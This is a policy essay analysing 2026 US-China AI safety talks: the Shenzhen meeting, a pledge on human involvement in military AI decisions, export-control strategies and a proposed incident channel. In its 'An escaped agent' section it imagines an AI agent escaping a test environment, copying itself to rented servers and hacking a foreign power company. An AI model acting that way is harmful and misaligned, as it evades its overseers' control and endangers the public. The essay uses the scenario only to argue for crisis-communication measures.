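Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. It was their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and warm words on both sides. According to Xinhua's Russian-language account, Xi said the two countries should increase contacts and coordination, prevent AI risks and make sure AI always stays under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects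 global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation.

The next day Bessent announced a more definite agreement. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he said the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should start without a human involved.

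The two promises differ when a commander orders an attack and releases a swarm of drones that choose their own targets. A human has launched the operation, so the promise about major operations holds, but no human has helped decide which particular targets to hit. The broader promise would rule out such weapons, which both armies may want. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

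McGuire had predicted before the Beijing summit that nuclear launch was the only military use of AI the two powers would agree to restrict. On the narrow reading, the Shenzhen agreement hardly contradicts that prediction, although it appears to. No general wants a machine to start a war by itself, so the agreement would require each army to give up about as little as the Lima pledge did.

It isn't clear whether officials also held the separate session due by November. On the 24th, a Caixin caption still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, so Washington could count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

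### McGuire's plan

Unlike most critics of a dialogue, McGuire supports holding one, but he wants it to deal only with safety and leave out export controls. He also thinks it will achieve little until the balance of power changes. He estimates that China is eight months behind the United States in AI, and he argues that its leaders believe they can catch up and won't accept limits on their models as long as they believe this.

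He sees three ways to change their minds. Washington could loosen export controls, let China catch up and hope it behaves well. It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to have the effect that the Cuban missile crisis had on American and Soviet leaders. Or it could tighten the controls until the American lead grew to 18 or 24 months, which is what he recommends. He says Chinese firms will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year, and that they depend on American chips, which they buy, smuggle or rent through the cloud.

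McGuire argues that if the American lead were that wide, Beijing would see American AI as a profound threat, and so would accept limits on its own models in return for even modest limits on American ones. It would also keep its word, because it would expect superior American AI to catch it cheating.

The last step needs more explanation. McGuire says an agreement made now would be impossible to verify, but he doesn't describe how better models would solve that problem. An American system might break into a Chinese lab's network and read its training records, but the lab could keep a secret project off the network. It's also unclear why an American government with a two-year lead would accept limits to please a rival with little leverage.

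Fear may not make a government more cautious, either. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, they could skip safety tests to save time. The Chinese commentators in Asia Times expect more controls to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent has already seen some of this, saying in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, as it tried to build its own. He added that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, which supports McGuire's argument.

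The administration adopted about half of the plan. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power, which closed one of the loopholes on McGuire's list. But the H200 remained on sale, and the AI dialogue had started as part of trade negotiations, where it is hardest to keep chips out of the bargaining.

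The evidence so far suggests that China has not gained any relief from US export controls through safety talks. Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, five months before he and Xi agreed to the talks, and the controls have tightened since the talks began.

### Talking without signing

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, also welcomed talks before the Beijing summit. Its main concern, set out in *AI Dialogue with China*, is that a productive dialogue can drift into a binding agreement, which then restrains only the side that honours it.

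It gives two historical examples. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began to build without limits. R Street argues that by then the other navies had spent years planning around restrictions that no longer applied to their most dangerous rival. In the second example, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, while the countries that complied did without such weapons.

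The naval example is weaker than R Street suggests. The treaty held Japan to three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage and required it to give two years' notice before ending the limits. The United States, which had far larger shipyards, might reasonably have preferred those terms to an unrestricted race, at least for the twelve years before Japan pulled out.

The Soviet case is harder to answer, because AI research is also easy to hide. But the United States had decided it didn't need offensive biological weapons and gave them up in 1969, three years before the convention, so the treaty required it to give up little more. An agreement on AI would be most dangerous where it stopped Americans from doing something they would otherwise have done. A promise not to release models that help terrorists make pathogens would mostly prohibit what American companies already say they want to avoid.

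R Street argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because counting a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, shows little about what it can do. That is true, but inspectors could count chips instead. McGuire compares the two countries by computing power, and large data centres are hard to conceal. But chip counts would not show what a lab was training, and a small, efficient model could still be dangerous. Chip counts might therefore support a limit on the largest training runs, but not a ban on a particular capability.

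R Street also objected to Bessent leading the talks. It argued that Treasury officials know about tariffs and currencies, and that they might produce a formal framework just to have something to announce after a summit. R Street had recommended crisis channels and work towards a shared view of military AI, and Bessent ended up announcing much of this. By late November both governments had agreed to a channel and, by Bessent's account, to human involvement in military decisions. Neither agreement sets an enforceable limit on American AI.

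### The politicians, and an argument they rarely made

The senators Semafor interviewed after the Beijing summit didn't divide along party lines. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, thought the two most powerful countries needed some baseline relationship, but he wanted details before giving his support. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, was the most sceptical. He said he didn't "see the path right now" because the two countries were competing more than cooperating.

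Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has focused on chip sales. His AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The bill would make it harder for any president to offer chips in return for safety promises, but it would not stop the talks. Anyone whose main fear is exploitation should probably prefer the bill to a boycott of the talks.

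The argument about the nature of the Chinese state, which was prominent in Liz Truss's letter, played a much smaller part in the debate over these talks. McGuire, R Street and the senators in Semafor's reporting never argue that Chinese officials mean the Party's security when they talk about AI safety. Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk did make that argument in 2026, but they were writing mainly about international rules rather than the talks.

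Party loyalty may explain some of that, since Republicans have less to gain from accusing Trump of flattering Xi. The subject of the talks probably matters too. When the worry is a model that can break into any operating system, whether the Chinese government will help stop an attack matters more than what a Chinese censor means by safety. Trump had also already lent Xi standing in far more visible ways than an AI dialogue, by giving him a state visit and, in Shenzhen, praising their "very special relationship".

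### Safety in parallel

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argues for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own models safer without waiting for a treaty or trusting the other to enforce one. He also recommends a limited comparison of testing methods, which this approach would allow.

Parallel measures avoid most of what R Street fears. If China stops testing its models, the United States loses only the time it spent testing its own. But a company under pressure from a competitor may decide that the tests take too long. They work best where a company or country would want them anyway, and less well where caution means falling behind.

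The former officials in Chow's article defend talks as a source of information about China's progress and weaknesses. The Yuyuan Tantian post suggests how talks could provide it. If Chinese officials discuss how to define a severe loss of control, they will have to reveal which behaviours they look for, and perhaps which they have seen. American officials will have to do the same. On McGuire's figures, China would learn more from this exchange because the United States is ahead. But the United States knows less about Chinese labs than China can read about American ones. American companies publish detailed safety reports, while DeepSeek reportedly does not publish its test results.

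### An escaped agent

The incident channel has the simplest justification of anything the two governments agreed to in 2026. Two countries can want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack without sharing values or a definition of safety.

An AI agent with Mythos's skill at hacking could escape an American company's test environment, copy itself to rented servers and begin breaking into the network of a Chinese power company. Engineers in China would see a skilled attack coming from American addresses. The Ministry of State Security, whose minister already regards American models as a new kind of cyber weapon, would very likely suspect the US government and might retaliate within hours.

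A message through the channel could prevent that. The Americans would say that the agent had escaped and that nobody had ordered the attack. They would list the servers it was using and explain how to block it. Even a Party official who didn't care about alignment and only wanted to keep the power on would find this information useful.

But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. The Chinese would have to judge the message by whether its details were correct and whether the attack stopped. A list of servers is easy to check. A description of the flaws the agent had used to get in would be more helpful, but American intelligence agencies might want to keep those flaws secret for their own use.

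The message also depends on the company noticing the escape, admitting it and telling Washington quickly, and then on somebody having the authority to call Beijing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Now suppose that the agent escapes from a lab in Shanghai and attacks an American power company. The sceptics' doubts about compliance are stronger here. The Chinese military didn't take the American call during the balloon incident, and an engineer in Shanghai might hesitate to report an accident that would embarrass the Party. The channel could fail completely, but the United States would be no worse off than without it, provided that American officials didn't treat Beijing's silence as proof that nothing had gone wrong.

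For hawks, the most important detail may be the meaning of "incident", which the September texts leave undefined. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, fears fakes of Chinese leaders. If someone made one with an American model, Beijing might report it through the channel and ask Washington to have the company act. The channel would then be serving the Party's political security, and hawks would have the example they lacked at Bletchley and Geneva. The United States could avoid this by limiting the definition to models that act without authorisation and to attacks on computer systems or the public's physical safety.

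### Reassuring the Party

Some supporters of engagement would go further and have Washington reassure Beijing that American AI does not threaten Party rule. They argue that if Chinese leaders expect the United States to use a vastly superior AI to bring them down, they have every reason to build their own as fast as possible, whatever the danger. Chinese leaders could be more careful if they no longer expected this.

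McGuire's plan depends on fear having the opposite effect. He wants Chinese leaders to regard American AI as a profound risk because he thinks they would then negotiate. The two proposals make incompatible assumptions about how the Party responds to fear, and there is little evidence from AI to show which is right. China's nuclear build-up suggests that a government that feels threatened may arm itself before it negotiates, if it negotiates at all.

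One Republican, James Lankford, has come fairly close to the reassuring view. He told Semafor that the Chinese would face "threats on their culture", just as Americans would. He treated AI's effect on Chinese society as a legitimate subject for talks, though he didn't propose to promise the Chinese anything.

How objectionable the proposal is depends on what the United States promises. A promise not to use AI to sabotage or overthrow the Chinese government would add little to the ordinary rule against intervening in other states, and it wouldn't require anyone to approve of the Communist Party. But Beijing might not believe it, because it can't verify American intentions and a president can't bind the next one.

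A promise about the output of AI models would be different. An American chatbot that gives a truthful account of the Tiananmen Square massacre threatens the Party's control of information, even though no one in Washington ordered it. To remove that threat, the United States would have to restrain American companies on the Party's behalf. That would plainly be political security, and hawks would be right to oppose it.

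An American diplomat might read the non-interference clause in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative as a ban on sabotage, while a Chinese official could later cite it against a chatbot. The AI passages in the September texts contain no such language. If Washington ever offers reassurance, naming the prohibited acts, such as attacks on government networks, would be safer than borrowing the Chinese clause.

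The United States might not gain much in return for promising to leave the Party in power. McGuire thinks the fear of falling further behind drives China's AI policy. That fear can have economic and military causes, such as American drones, that a promise about regime change would not address.

### The September dispute over slowing down

In September, an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set off a public dispute about slowing AI development. The dispute tested an assumption hawks often make, that Beijing likes Western talk of AI safety because it might persuade Americans to slow down. Beijing responded with an accusation of fearmongering. Trump rejected a slowdown, and during Xi's visit he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

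If Chinese leaders only wanted the United States to hold itself back, they had good reason to praise the essay. In the same month as a summit on AI, the head of the company that built Mythos had opened a debate about slowing down. Beijing could have encouraged that debate without giving anything up.

There are several possible reasons they didn't come. A slowdown in both countries would leave China behind for longer. The Party is also relying on AI to modernise the economy, and its adoption targets don't allow for a pause. And Amodei is an awkward ally for Beijing, because he has long argued for strict controls on selling chips to China. A Chinese official could see a call for caution from him as another way of keeping China in second place.

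The last suspicion, that a rival might call for safety to hold the other side back, resembles Bill Drexel's in 2023, with the countries reversed.

This weakens the version of the exploitation claim in which China uses safety talk to gain time, at least as an account of what Beijing wanted in 2026. But it also does little to support the case for engagement. TC260 published its warning about self-improving AI in the same month. A government that issues such a warning while accusing others of fearmongering may take the danger seriously and still refuse to slow down, as McGuire expects.

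The talks were also unlikely to persuade Washington to slow AI development. In Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump argued against regulation. That left the two governments with measures that required neither to slow down, such as warning each other about accidents and comparing tests.
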